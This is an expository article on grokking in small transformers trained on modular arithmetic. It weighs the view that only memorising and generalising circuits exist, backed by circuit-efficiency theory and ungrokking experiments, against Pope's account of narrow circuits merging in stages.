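# Grokking: are there intermediate circuits between memorising and generalising?

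## Grokking, circuits and the two questions in dispute

In grokking, a small neural network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples early, keeps failing on all other examples for a long time, and then, with training unchanged, learns to answer those correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking*, using small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models. In their lead example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible problems. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 updates, but it needed close to a million to do as well on the other half, where it improved very little in the first 100,000.

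Researchers disagree about what a grokking network contains between memorising its training data and generalising. Some hold that it has only two kinds of mechanism, one that has memorised the training answers and one that carries out the true rule, and that training shifts the network's reliance from the first to the second. Others hold that small, narrow mechanisms merge in stages into broader ones. Much of the evidence comes from a single task, addition modulo a prime, which Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) call the fruit fly of grokking in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*.

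### The task

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A sum that reaches 113 wraps round to 0, so 50 + 70 comes to 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, which fit into a square table with one answer per cell. The experimenter picks some cells at random as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set, and the network has to predict the missing answers. Each number is given to the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50.

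Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and here also one update, because each update used the whole set. The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Its accuracy on the remaining 70% stayed low (blind guessing would score just under 1%) until it rose to near 100% after around 10,000 epochs. Four further runs from different random starting points showed the same delay.

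The delay depends a good deal on the amount of training data and the operation being learned. When Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects, using 25–30% of the table for training, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise together and there is no delay to study, which is why *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the pairs modulo 97. On some operations, networks did not generalise within the allotted training time. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even when it covered 95% of the table.

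### Logits, loss and weight decay

A network can keep changing after it gets every training example right, because training reduces a loss rather than the number of errors.

For each pair of inputs, the network produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all 113 exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on every training pair has perfect training accuracy and a loss of about 0.05. At 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. The loss can therefore keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, and a network that is already right can lower it simply by making its logits larger,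 usually through larger parameters.

Weight decay pushes the other way. It adds a penalty to the loss, (α/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the overall size of the network's parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training settles where the two pressures balance. On a simpler task, Pearce and colleagues found that with too little weight decay the network never got past memorising, with more it grokked, with more still it generalised straight away, and with too much it learned nothing. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok on modular arithmetic without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). However, the division run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot fully explain grokking.

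A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that maps inputs to outputs. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, count only mechanisms that run from the inputs to the logits, so that each circuit could do the whole task by itself. A memorising circuit in this sense is effectively a lookup table that is right on the training pairs and no better than chance on the others. A generalising circuit carries out the true rule and is therefore right on unseen pairs too. Many parameter settings can carry out the same rule, so each label covers a family of circuits.

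### What the grokked network computes

Nanda and colleagues worked out which generalising circuit their network had learned. It does addition by rotation. Write w_k for 2πk/113, the angle that corresponds to one step along a wave with k full cycles in 113 steps. For a handful of values of k, the network does the following:

1. It turns the inputs a and b into cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), which places each number on a circle.
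2. It multiplies the two cosines together, multiplies the two sines together, and subtracts the second product from the first. By a standard trigonometric identity the result is cos(w_k(a+b)), and a similar combination gives the matching sine. This adds the two angles.
3. For every candidate answer c it rotates back by c, which gives cos(w_k(a+b−c)).
4. It adds up these cosines over the values of k, each with its own coefficient. The total is the logit for c.

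In the run modulo 113 the network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies.

In the earlier example of 50 + 70, the correct answer is c = 7. This makes a+b−c exactly 113, so every wave has completed a whole number of cycles and every cosine equals 1, which happens at no other answer. At c = 15, a+b−c is 105. The wave with k = 14 is still at 0.998, but the wave with k = 35 is at −0.990, so the two nearly cancel. At c = 104 both of those waves are high, and the wave with k = 52 is needed to lower the total.

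One wave alone would rank the correct answer first, but its lead over the nearest rival would be only about 0.0015, so a gap of five logits would require a coefficient above 3,000. Several waves together produce the same gap with much smaller coefficients, which weight decay favours.

The evidence for this algorithm is strong, at least for these networks. A sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all the other wave components from the logits, the loss fell by 70%; deleting the key frequencies reduced performance to chance. The four runs from other starting points used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. However, *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which changing the initial parameters or training settings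 led to qualitatively different algorithms for the same sums.

### Two questions that come apart

Arguments about grokking often conflate two questions. The first is whether any circuit lies between memorising and generalising. The second is whether training finds the general solution by chance or that solution grows steadily. The published positions do not consistently pair the absence of an intermediate circuit with chance, or the presence of one with steady growth.

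Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, offered an early guess in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He suggested that memorising functions are complicated and training gets them only to a probability of, say, 0.95 on the correct answer, while the true function is simpler and easily reaches 0.99. In his account, training quickly finds a memorising function, then moves "mostly randomly" until it happens to hit the general one, where the model's confidence rises and training stays. This implied that nothing lies between the two, which Shah made explicit in February 2022 when he commented that simple mathematical tasks might be a setting with "only two solutions".

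He was replying to Quintin Pope (2022), who argued in *Hypothesis* that shallow circuits combine into slightly more general ones, which combine in turn until a single circuit covers the whole task. On this view, the network midway through training is a collection of intermediate circuits, each correct in some region of the table, and progress is gradual.

In 2023 Shah, writing with Varma and colleagues, dropped chance from his explanation but kept the assumption that there are no intermediate circuits. Their theory, in which weight decay favours whichever circuit yields large logits from small parameters, still "relies on there being no circuits in between". The generalising circuit is slow to learn and continues to strengthen long after training accuracy is perfect, for which they cite measurements that Nanda and colleagues made during training.

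Test accuracy can rise sharply even if the generalising circuit grows steadily and no other circuit forms in between, because accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. Suppose that on some unseen pair the memorising circuit adds 10 to the logit of a wrong answer, while the generalising circuit's contribution to the correct answer's logit climbs slowly from 0 to 12. The network's answer is wrong until that contribution passes 10, and correct from then on. If many pairs cross at about the same time, accuracy jumps although the circuit is growing slowly. Such a network is an interpolation, in that its output mixes two circuits in changing proportions and no third circuit need exist. Pearce and colleagues saw something like this in a network trained to judge whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 0s and 1s held an odd number of 1s. Test loss dropped sharply, yet most of the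 weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. Smooth change in the weights is therefore not evidence for an intermediate circuit, nor is a sudden rise in accuracy evidence against one.

A network could also reach intermediates in distinct steps. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a two-layer network that learns modular addition one wave at a time. Inactive neurons first compete for a useful direction; then one wave switches on, the loss falls quickly, and the next competition begins. This was not a grokking run, since the network did not first memorise a training set and generalise later. The inputs were also built from just three waves of unequal strength. The example shows that a network can reach intermediates in distinct steps, but not that this happens in grokking.

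| Position | Does anything lie in between? | How does the general solution arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Shah in 2021, Alignment Newsletter | No | By chance |
| Pope in 2022 | Yes | Gradually, as circuits merge |
| Varma and colleagues in 2023 | No | By steady growth |
| *Alternating Gradient Flows* in 2025 (not a grokking run) | Yes, as components | In separate steps |

### Three senses of "intermediate circuit"

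The entries under "in between" hide a further difficulty, because people have meant at least three things by an intermediate circuit.

It can mean a *partly general rule*, one that is right on some unseen inputs and wrong on the rest. Pope's example for multiplication modulo p is ordinary multiplication, which is correct whenever the product is below p. For addition, the obvious candidate is symmetry. A network that has memorised 20 + 31 and ignores the order of the inputs also gets 31 + 20 right. With 30% of the table in the training set, such a network would get roughly 30% of the test pairs right without having learned to add. Shah raised this point in the discussion under Pope's post, about a run in which accuracy on unseen pairs was already almost one half when training accuracy reached 100%. This sense matters most to the original dispute, because Pope's stages consist of such rules.

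It can also mean a *less efficient general circuit*, which is right on every input, seen or unseen, but needs larger parameters than the final circuit to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues suspect that circuits using different sets of key frequencies differ in efficiency, and they speculate that some networks strengthen a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last. This is consistent with their claim that there are no circuits between the memorising and generalising families, because every circuit in the series is a generalising one.

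Finally, it can mean a *component* of the final algorithm, such as one of the five waves. A component need not be a circuit in the strict sense, because it may be of little use until the others are in place. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such components at the level of single neurons. In the paper's two-layer networks, each neuron settles on one frequency and gives a noisy signal by itself, and the network gets the correct sum only through something like a majority vote across many neurons.

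The last two senses are hard to separate for modular addition. A single perfect wave ranks the correct answer first for every pair, so strictly it is both a component and a very inefficient general circuit. But the waves in a real network are only approximate, and their errors would easily exceed the correct answer's lead of 0.0015, so it seems better to treat a lone wave as a component.

Evidence for intermediate circuits in one sense is not evidence for them in the others. A network that learns its frequencies one after another builds the final algorithm from components, but this does not show whether any rule exists that gets a third of the unseen pairs right. A network that stays at 50% test accuracy for a long time might be following a partly general rule, but it might equally have a weak general circuit whose output outweighs the memorising circuit's on half of the test pairs. A proof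 that modular addition has no partly general rules beyond symmetry would be strong evidence against Pope's stages on that task, but it would not rule out a succession of increasingly efficient general circuits.

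## The view that only two kinds of circuit exist

By 2023, Shah's 2021 guess had become a theory with testable predictions. The experiments support much of the theory, but they provide only indirect evidence about its assumption that there is no partly general rule between the lookup table and the true rule.

### Shah's guess

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah supposed that training stalls at a complicated memorising function that gives the training answers a probability of about 0.95. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, would then keep changing them until it happened to reach the simpler general function, which gives a probability of 0.99. On these figures, the general function removes about four-fifths of the loss that remains after memorising, so training would stay there once it arrived.

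Shah thought the biggest problem with his guess was that, if memorising functions are the complicated ones, a larger network should mainly help memorising, whereas he expected it to help the general function. He thought this might be resolved by the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network trains well because it happens to contain a small subnetwork suited to the task.

### Why some tasks might have only two solutions

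In February 2022 Shah defended the guess against Pope, who had objected that memorising is easy because a network only has to detect each input and output the stored answer. Shah replied that such a table still takes many parameters, and that only one training example reinforces each entry, so the probability of the stored answer could well stall at 0.95. He added that a network that gave every training answer probability 1 would have no gradient. Since grokking networks keep changing, they must give their memorised answers probabilities below 1.

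He accepted that most neural networks probably do work as Pope described, and that this is why their performance tends to improve smoothly with training. But most networks don't visibly grok, so he wanted an explanation of grokking that would not apply to them. He proposed that grokking happens only when the structure of the task rules out intermediate circuits, so the network goes straight from the lookup table to the true rule.

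This argument is reasonable, but it uses the rarity of grokking to infer that intermediate steps are missing, and Shah himself suggested another reason for the rarity: the time a network needs to grok may rise exponentially with the complexity of the task. Simple arithmetic might then be the only setting in which anyone had trained a network long enough to see grokking, and its rarity would not be evidence about what lies between memorising and generalising.

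Shah also suggested a test. If a network has already found the general function when grokking starts, and is slow only because its gradients are tiny, then a much higher learning rate (the size of each update) should speed up the rest. He thought a merger in stages would not predict this. When one reader tried it on modular addition, a tenfold increase cut the grokking phase from about 1,700 steps to 150. In Pope's runs, however, a tenfold increase after 1,000 steps kept the network from ever generalising fully. A fiftyfold increase did speed up generalisation, but only after training accuracy had collapsed to the level of accuracy on unseen examples. On modular division, a fivefold increase at the start of grokking wiped out the network's progress. Shah conceded that this counted against his account. These were quick, informal runs, and Pope doubted that a speed-up would have favoured either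 side.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues kept the idea that memorising yields less confident answers, but they attributed this to the size of the parameters needed to produce large logits rather than to complexity itself. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. The pressure to reduce the training loss strengthens an efficient circuit more, and weight decay weakens it less, so it should end up stronger than an inefficient one.

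In written answers about the work of Varma and colleagues, Shah described a core assumption behind it: one network can learn several ways of reaching low loss in parallel. Their explanation of grokking then needs three ingredients:

1. Two families of circuits do well on the training data, one that generalises and one that memorises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one.
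3. The generalising circuit is slower to learn, so the memorising circuit is stronger early on.

Under these conditions, the network memorises first because that is faster. The generalising circuit grows later. It produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm, so training can keep lowering the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. Test performance improves once the generalising circuit is strong enough relative to the memorising one.

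### A simulation with two lookup tables

To show that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation that contains no real network. Two fixed tables stand in for the circuits. For each input, a table gives a score of 1 to one answer and 0 to the other 112. The generalising table, G, picks the correct answer for every input. The memorising table, M, picks the correct answer for training inputs and a particular wrong answer for each test input. The simulated network's output is

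logits = w_G × G + w_M × M

and training changes only the two weights. On a training input the correct answer scores w_G + w_M. On a test input the correct answer scores w_G and the wrong one scores w_M, so the network gets it right as soon as w_G exceeds w_M. Since the same two weights apply to every input, test accuracy in the simulation can only be 0 or 100%.

Each circuit's weight is the product of two subweights, such as w_G = w_G1 × w_G2 for the generalising circuit, so that their starting values control how fast the circuit grows. The gradient on one subweight is proportional to the size of the other, so a product of small subweights grows slowly at first and faster as both increase. In the main run, the first subweight of each pair started at 0, and the second started at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one. The memorising circuit's weight, w_M, therefore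 initially grows 40,000 times faster than w_G, because the starting speed depends on the square of the second subweight.

The last part of the model is the parameter norm. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so making the output w times larger only requires multiplying the parameters by w^(1/κ). In the model, a circuit with weight w therefore has a parameter norm of w^(1/κ) × P, where P is the circuit's norm at a weight of 1. A lower P means a more efficient circuit. Weight decay penalises the square of the norm, w^(2/κ) × P². The simulation used κ = 1.2.

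| Run | P_G | P_M | Second subweight at the start (generalising / memorising) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Falls after a long delay |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Stays high |
| Both circuits equally fast | 1 | 2 | 1 / 1 | Falls immediately, along with training loss |

In the run with all three ingredients, w_G did not start to grow significantly until about step 2,500. It then took over from w_M, and the total parameter norm fell.

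Varma and colleagues removed the generalising circuit's greater efficiency and its slower learning one at a time. They did not run the simulation without a generalising circuit, without which nothing could have lowered the test loss. They also didn't add a third table that was right on part of the test set. The simulation shows that two circuits are enough to produce grokking, which is all they claimed for it, but it can't show that real networks have only two.

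### When the model predicts a mixture

Whether a trained network should end up with one circuit or a blend of both depends on κ. For example, suppose the total training logit, w_G + w_M, is fixed at 10, so that every split fits the training data equally well and only weight decay distinguishes them. With P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, the weight-decay penalty is w_G^(2/κ) + 4 × w_M^(2/κ).

| w_G | w_M | Cost when κ = 1 | Cost when κ = 3 |
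|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 18.6 |

At κ = 1, the split with the lowest penalty is 80% generalising and 20% memorising. The penalty rises with the square of each weight, so a small weight adds very little, even on an inefficient circuit. At κ = 3, each extra unit of weight adds less than the one before, so the penalty is lowest when all the weight is on a single circuit, and the generalising circuit has the lower penalty of the two.

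These results agree with a theorem that Varma and colleagues prove. For ordinary weight decay and κ below 2, the best weights are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). At κ = 1 this is P^(−2), so a circuit with twice the P gets a quarter of the weight, a split of 80% to 20%. At the simulation's value of 1.2 it is P^(−3), and the split is about 89% to 11%. When κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes all the weight.

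The model therefore predicts an even mixture of two equally efficient circuits if κ is below 2, and only one of them otherwise. Varma and colleagues did not know in advance which case would apply to real networks, so they regarded semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial test accuracy, as something their theory allowed but did not strictly imply.

The theorem holds for any number of circuits, provided that they all produce the same logits on the training data. Suppose a third circuit had P = 1.5, halfway between the other two. At κ = 1, the best split would be about 59% for the generalising circuit, 26% for the third circuit and 15% for the memorising one. The third circuit could be a partly general rule combined with a table of its exceptions. The mathematics of efficiency doesn't rule out such a circuit, so its absence is a separate assumption about the task.

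The exact percentages are not forecasts for real networks, because the formula adds the circuits' squared norms as if the circuits shared no parameters. In a discussion of the work of Varma and colleagues, Shah said that the team had initially expected the power law in κ to hold in real grokking networks, but that basically all their evidence seemed to contradict it. He did not rule out that they had measured the wrong thing.

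### Efficiency and the amount of data

The simulation assumes that the generalising circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues explain why it should be by considering what happens when the training set gains an example. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer, so it needs no change and its efficiency stays the same. A memorising circuit has to store another answer, which takes more parameter norm, so memorising should become less efficient as the dataset grows. With only a handful of examples, a lookup table needs very little parameter norm and is probably the more efficient of the two. The two efficiencies should therefore cross at some dataset size, called the critical dataset size. The network should grok when the dataset is far larger than this and keep memorising when it is far smaller.

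They tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random labels, where there is no rule to learn, and assumed that the whole parameter norm at the end of training was used for memorising. To isolate generalising, they trained networks on large datasets and kept only the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the cosine waves of the known algorithm. They then varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random starting point, and recorded the parameter norm and the logit of the correct answer.

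As predicted, the random-label networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach a given logit when they had more examples to store, while the generalising networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. However, the results varied a lot between starting points, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

In his answers about the work of Varma and colleagues, Shah roughly estimated the critical dataset size at 500 to 1,000 examples. At those sizes, the memorising networks had parameter norms between 27 and 33, the usual range for the generalising networks. That range of sizes is 4–8% of the table, far less than the 30% that Nanda and colleagues used in their main run.

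The experiment's weak point is its use of random labels. Shah acknowledged in the discussion of the paper by Varma and colleagues that networks trained on them may differ in a relevant way from the memorising circuit in a network learning real sums. For example, a lookup table for real sums can treat 20 + 31 and 31 + 20 as one entry, which random labels make impossible. At 1,000 examples this would save only about 4% of the entries, because few pairs would have their mirror image in the training set, so it should barely affect the estimate. A regularity that covered more of the table could matter more, and random labels would hide that too.

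### Ungrokking

A more surprising prediction from the critical dataset size was that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a dataset below that size, because memorising again becomes more efficient than generalising. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. It resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, but ungrokking involves only removing training examples.

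They also predicted that final test accuracy would drop sharply around the critical size as the dataset shrinks. They expected the strength of weight decay not to affect final test accuracy, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient, and a stronger penalty does not change that.

To test this, they trained networks on the entire addition table, continued training on a small subset of it, and measured accuracy on the remaining pairs once the network had converged. They repeated this with different subset sizes and strengths of weight decay. Test accuracy fell sharply from high to near zero as the subset shrank, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost the same. Nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutations also showed clear ungrokking, and for most of them the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

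This result is good evidence for the efficiency theory, because several rival theories would not have predicted it. Shah went through some of them in the discussion of the paper by Varma and colleagues. If grokking is slow because good internal representations are hard to learn, a grokked network already has them and should not lose them. If training is a random walk among solutions that fit the data, and the network can wander away from the general solution, grokked networks should sometimes ungrok on an unchanged dataset. That did not happen, even in runs that lasted much longer than grokking took. If the network can't wander away, it should never ungrok. The experiment therefore counts against the random wandering in Shah's own 2021 guess.

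Varma and colleagues concluded, however, that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting point and course of training affect which circuits a network finds. In one sweep over seven dataset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, networks at an intermediate size settled at middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues also found that ungrokking networks ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training pairs, while a network trained from scratch reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. If final accuracy depended only on the relative efficiency of two fixed circuits, the starting point should not matter.

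### Did the experiments test for anything in between?

Varma and colleagues state the assumption of only two kinds of circuit explicitly in their paper's discussion of more realistic networks. They expect a language model to need many families of circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. They say modular arithmetic has just two clusters of circuits with nothing in between, and they attribute the sharp rise in test performance to this. Shah had drawn much the same distinction between tasks in 2022.

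However, their efficiency experiment could not have revealed a partly general rule, because it compared only networks at the two extremes. The networks trained on random labels had no rule to learn, and the team selected generalising networks that relied almost entirely on the final algorithm.

Their way of measuring the two circuits inside a single network has a similar limitation. They count the part of the logits that consists of the algorithm's cosine waves as generalising and the rest as memorising, since they have no independent description of how memorising works. They justify this with the hypothesis that these two families of circuit are the only ones that matter for the loss. If a network contained a partly general rule, this method would divide its logits between the two categories, and no third circuit would show up.

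There is at least one candidate for such a rule. In a footnote, Varma and colleagues describe at least two versions of memorising, one that gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a) and one that does not. They call both memorising because the difference does not affect their analysis. This is fair for a theory about efficiency, but in the dispute with Pope the version that ignores order counts as a partly general rule, although a very limited one.

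The sharpness of ungrokking is probably the best indirect evidence against more substantial intermediates. A rule that is right on half the table, combined with a memorised list of exceptions, would lose efficiency more slowly than a plain lookup table as the dataset grew. It might then be more efficient than both the lookup table and the full algorithm over some range of dataset sizes. Networks trained on datasets in that range would settle at partial accuracy, producing a step in the curve. A sharp fall suggests that any such range is narrow. But some networks did settle at middling accuracy, which a mixture of two circuits could produce just as well as a third circuit could. In the discussion of the paper by Varma and colleagues, Shah stood by the two-circuit assumption but granted that the paper supports it less clearly than it supports his claim about confidence.

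One detailed run also does not fit the idea of two fixed circuits. In a grokking run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the network had perfect training accuracy by step 200. Between steps 200 and 1,500, the logits of both circuits rose while the total parameter norm fell. This could not happen in the simulation, where each circuit has a fixed efficiency and more weight always increases the norm. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network was becoming more efficient, possibly by shedding irrelevant parameters. The run is compatible with less efficient general circuits forming along the way, though it is not evidence of a partly general rule.

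### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues consider their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. In their theory, efficiency matters because of weight decay, but Power and colleagues trained a network on division that grokked without it.

They reply that this makes the explanation incomplete rather than wrong. They suspect that something else, such as implicit regularisation, also favours generalising circuits. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions rather than others even without an explicit penalty. If the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay, weaker weight decay should slow grokking but not eliminate it, which fits what researchers have seen. The reply is plausible, but the paper does not measure the second effect or show that it favours the same circuits. For now, the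 theory is well supported only for networks trained with weight decay.

They also left open why generalising circuits develop more slowly. Later work on the two-way competition has looked more closely at speed.

### Competing speeds

The idea that two mechanisms compete did not depend on modular addition or on circuit efficiency. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill et al., 2023) studied sparse parity, the kind of odd-or-even task that Pearce and colleagues also used. It found that a small group of neurons grew rapidly in norm and came to dominate the network's predictions, while the other neurons slowly shrank. The paper interpreted grokking as a competition between two largely distinct subnetworks, a dense one that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well.

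Other researchers considered network size, which had been the problem with Shah's original guess. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) showed that larger models could memorise more of the 12,769 pairs in the modulo-113 table when all the labels were random. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye asked whether this capacity determines when grokking begins.

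A network large enough to memorise its training set does not necessarily grok. Song and Ye tested this on modular division with two-layer transformers, using half the table for training. From random-label experiments, they estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, the training set has 6,328 pairs and each label takes about 6.85 bits to specify, for a total of roughly 43,000 bits, which a network of about 55,000 parameters should be able to hold. Networks larger than this often generalised straight away, with no grokking.

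Song and Ye measured a memorising time and a generalising time for each size of network. The memorising time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels with the same information content as the real training set. The generalising time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. They expected a network to grok only if its memorising time was shorter. In small networks, the generalising time was shorter. As the networks grew, both times fell, but memorising time initially fell more steeply and became the shorter of the two.

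They compared this crossing with the smallest network that showed a delay in all ten of its runs. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. The crossing was a better predictor than memory capacity alone, but grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than it predicted. The association held when they varied weight decay, learning rate, the share of training data and the arithmetic operation, though the size of the error changed. The tests on network depth and on the scale of the initial parameters were inconclusive.

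According to the formulas they fitted to these measurements, the curves for division modulo 113 cross at roughly 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed to hold the training set. In very large networks, memorising time levels off while generalising time continues to fall, so the curves cross a second time. Consistent grokking should occur only between the two crossings. The formulas predict that this range narrows for larger primes and disappears at about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Song and Ye's tests on larger primes matched the predicted trend but not the exact boundary. They still found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

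These results partly answer Shah's worry about size. Larger networks memorise faster, as his guess implied, but they also generalise faster. In the fitted formula, each doubling of the parameter count cuts the generalising time by slightly more than half. The delay appears because, near the point where grokking begins, extra size speeds up memorising more than generalising. This affects only which solution the network reaches first, and the larger networks still generalise in the end.

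Song and Ye divide learning into a memorising process and a generalising process, so their results do not test whether there are intermediate stages. They also acknowledge that a network may memorise some examples while it is learning the rule, so their generalising time may not measure generalising alone. A network that built the general solution by merging partly general rules would also have a generalising time, and comparing that time with the memorising time could predict the start of grokking equally well.

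## The view that small circuits merge by stages

Song and Ye measured how long networks take to generalise, but not what happens inside a network during that time. In February 2022, Pope had proposed that training merges narrow circuits into broader ones, and that the true rule is the broadest of them. He thought this was probably true but had not tested it. Later experiments have weakened several of his supporting arguments, but few of those experiments directly address whether merging happens.

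### Reinforcement by coverage

Pope asked why a network would keep learning once its training loss is near zero. He proposed that gradient descent favours circuits that make correct predictions on more of the training data. Each training example tends to strengthen the circuits that predict it correctly. If a circuit works for only one example, updates for the others tend to erode it, as in catastrophic forgetting. Circuits that work for many examples are strengthened more often, so they recover more easily and last longer, although narrow circuits appear first because they are easier to form.

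Pope's example uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that detect particular symbols in the input and pass on information about them. One head recognises the pair (x₁, y₁) and outputs its answer, and a second head does the same for (x₂, y₂). A single head could instead recognise either pair and output the matching answer. Pope expected training to favour the single head, because both examples reinforce it.

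The single head is still a lookup table. Pope pointed out that both arrangements would probably fail on unseen pairs, and that by "general" he meant only the number of training examples a circuit gets right. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a lookup table for the whole training set, if it counts as one circuit, is exactly as general in this sense as the true rule. To close the gap, Pope supposed that at some point a single circuit can fit in more correct answers only by modelling the process that produced them. That is a claim about which solution is more efficient, and it brings his account close to circuit efficiency.

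Forgetting between updates should matter most when each update uses only a few examples. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set in every update, so every stored answer was reinforced each time, and their networks still grokked. Forgetting between updates can't be why coverage matters in that setting, but coverage could still matter because a circuit that serves all 3,830 training pairs is reinforced by every one of them.

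Ungrokking is harder to explain by coverage. When Varma and colleagues continued training a grokked network on a small subset of the data, the general circuit still handled every remaining pair, while each entry in a lookup table would have handled only one. Coverage therefore doesn't explain why the network would return to a table. Pope could reply that one circuit can hold an entire small table, but that circuit would only equal the general one in coverage, and something like efficiency would have to explain why the network favours the table.

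### What the network contains midway

Pope thought that a network moves from narrow circuits to a general one in stages. For any group of training examples, he supposed, most of each prediction comes at first from narrow circuits and a small part from a partly formed broader one. Training refines the broader circuit until that circuit can handle the whole group and fairly quickly replaces the narrow ones. The broader circuits later merge in the same way.

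The first mergers only produce larger tables, and rules that apply beyond the training data come later. His example, which he calls a linear approximation to multiplication modulo p, starts with ordinary multiplication, which works for products below p. If the product lies between p and 2p, the answer is the product minus p. In general, if the product lies from m × p up to (m + 1) × p, the answer is the product minus m × p. A network midway through grokking might hold several of these rules, each correct for its own range of products. The last merger would produce a circuit that works out m from the product and subtracts m × p.

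Each band covers a small part of the table. Modulo 97, plain multiplication gives the right answer for 652 of the 9,409 pairs, about 7%, and covering the whole table takes 96 bands. Pope offered the bands as an illustration of what a network might do, and did not claim that anyone had found them. The rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues later found for addition doesn't resemble a merger of such rules, because each of its waves runs across the whole table. Regional rules may still form earlier and then disappear.

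In one replication of grokking, the training loss repeatedly jumped and fell back, and the loss on unseen examples jumped at the same moments. Pope interpreted each spike as a merger, in which one broader circuit replaced several narrow ones. He was unsure why this should raise the loss, but suspected that the old and new circuits both contribute to the output on the same examples for a while, and so distort it. Shah suggested that the spikes might instead be failed attempts to find the general circuit. Neither reading has much support, since Varma and colleagues saw no such oscillations in most of their experiments. Grokking therefore doesn't require spikes, though mergers might still happen without them.

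Pope also argued from the slowness of grokking. In the division run of Power and colleagues, he measured accuracy on unseen problems rising from about step 30,000 to about step 800,000, roughly three-quarters of the run. The rise looks sudden only because the graph has a logarithmic time axis. He argued that a network that found a complete general circuit by chance should switch to it quickly, whereas many rounds of merging should take a long time. Shah replied that gradients are tiny after memorising, so any switch would be slow. By 2023 Pope himself explained the pace of this run differently. Its only regularisation, he said, came from numerical errors in the loss calculation, which the training algorithm amplified. He acknowledged that grokking can be rapid with weight decay. The length of the transition therefore seems to depend heavily on the training setup, which makes it poor evidence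 for the number of stages.

The replication gave more support to a different observation. The loss on unseen examples began to fall at about step 13,000, while the floor of the training loss did not begin to fall until about step 23,000. Shah granted that his guess did not predict this. The efficiency theory makes it less puzzling, at least for a network with weight decay, because such a network can reduce its total loss by shrinking its parameters while its training loss stays the same.

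### Does every stage have to be useful?

Pope also liked his account because it resembled biological evolution, which builds complex structures from simpler ones that already work. In an August 2022 write-up, Nanda gave an example that this kind of account cannot fully explain.

The task was to predict symbols in a random sequence that contained one repeated stretch. A transformer solves it with two attention heads. The first records which symbol came just before each position. The second uses this record to find the symbol that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and predicts that it will come next. The network learned both heads, although neither would have been a useful stage by itself. Because the sequence is otherwise random, the first head's record doesn't improve predictions without the second head, and the second head can't find the right symbol without that record.

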